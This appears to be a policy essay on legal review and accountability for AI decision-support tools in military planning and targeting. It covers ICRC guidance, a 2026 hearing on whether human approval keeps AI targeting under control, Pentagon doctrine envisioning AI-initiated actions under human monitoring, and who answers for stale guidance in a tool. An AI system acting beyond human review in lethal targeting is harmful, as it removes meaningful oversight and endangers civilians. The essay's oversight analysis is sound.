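Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software counts as a "means or method of warfare". The case for a legal review is strongest when the software shapes how a force attacks, and weakest when it only drafts timetables. A review can't establish that every later plan will be lawful, so commanders still have to check each attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews calls for a new one when a state modifies a weapon in a way that alters its function. By analogy, a tool should get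 a new review if it has learned to recommend a new kind of attack, but doesn't need one if it has only learned a convoy's usual speed.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has also recommended that AI decision support should help people make the judgements the law requires of them, not replace those judgements. This is advice to governments, not law. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, cites a separate call by the committee for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

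### The dispute over human checks

At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses argued that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, included decision-support systems, but the dispute at the hearing was about targeting.

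The Pentagon says that people make the decisions. Hegseth told senators in the spring that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Lyngaas adds that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the steps before a strike.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine revised in April envisions future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Officers would then have to intervene to stop an action, because withholding approval would no longer be enough.

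The witnesses and the Pentagon could both be right about current practice. An officer may approve every strike, as the Pentagon maintains, and still have too little time or information to reject a bad one. The pace of strikes alone doesn't show whether officers have enough time. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days with Maven's help, or about 342 a day. Checking each for ten minutes would take 57 hours of work a day, and whether that is feasible depends on how many qualified people share it. The Pentagon has not published the share of unsound targets that reviewers rejected.

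Investigators also need records of what the software contributed. Some Democrats have asked whether AI was partly at fault in a US strike that hit an Iranian elementary school in February. Hehir writes that the department could not determine whether AI had played a part in reported strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. Briseño (2026) reports in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* that, a week after the hearing, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials with concerns that the Pentagon had put adoption ahead of governance.

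These arguments apply only partly to planning. Checking a target means deciding, sometimes within minutes, whether a force may strike a particular object. Staff checking a plan may have hours to judge whether a whole scheme of movement, fires and supply makes sense. But a plan can include targeting decisions, such as artillery fire near a town, and approving the plan should not count as a separate check on each strike.

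### Answering for a departed officer's guidance

Suppose an intelligence officer records that a riverside district has no civilians, then leaves for another post. Four months later families have returned, but the tool still ranks plans as though the district were empty, and the new commander approves a plan that shells it.

The commander answers for that decision, because whoever approves a plan is responsible for what it does. The law of war generally judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If the screen showed that the entry was four months old, it would be hard to excuse a commander who never asked for a newer report. If the tool included the entry in a score without showing it, the commander would still be responsible for the attack, but investigators should also question whoever approved the tool.

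The departed officer should answer for recording the fact honestly and carefully and for giving it a sensible scope, but it would be unfair to blame that officer for a use four months later that nobody asked about. Anyone who widened the scope or renewed the entry is responsible for that change. The vendor may be at fault if the contract required the entry to expire and the software kept using it.

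None of this is much use unless the tool can show which guidance affected the plan, who entered it and who last approved it. Every entry that can change a ranking should have an owner who still works at the headquarters. US Army officers taking command of a unit already inventory and sign for its equipment, and they could do the same with its stored guidance. Reviewing 400 entries at a minute each would take less than seven hours. The tool should suspend any entry that the new owner won't sign for, except binding limits from higher headquarters.
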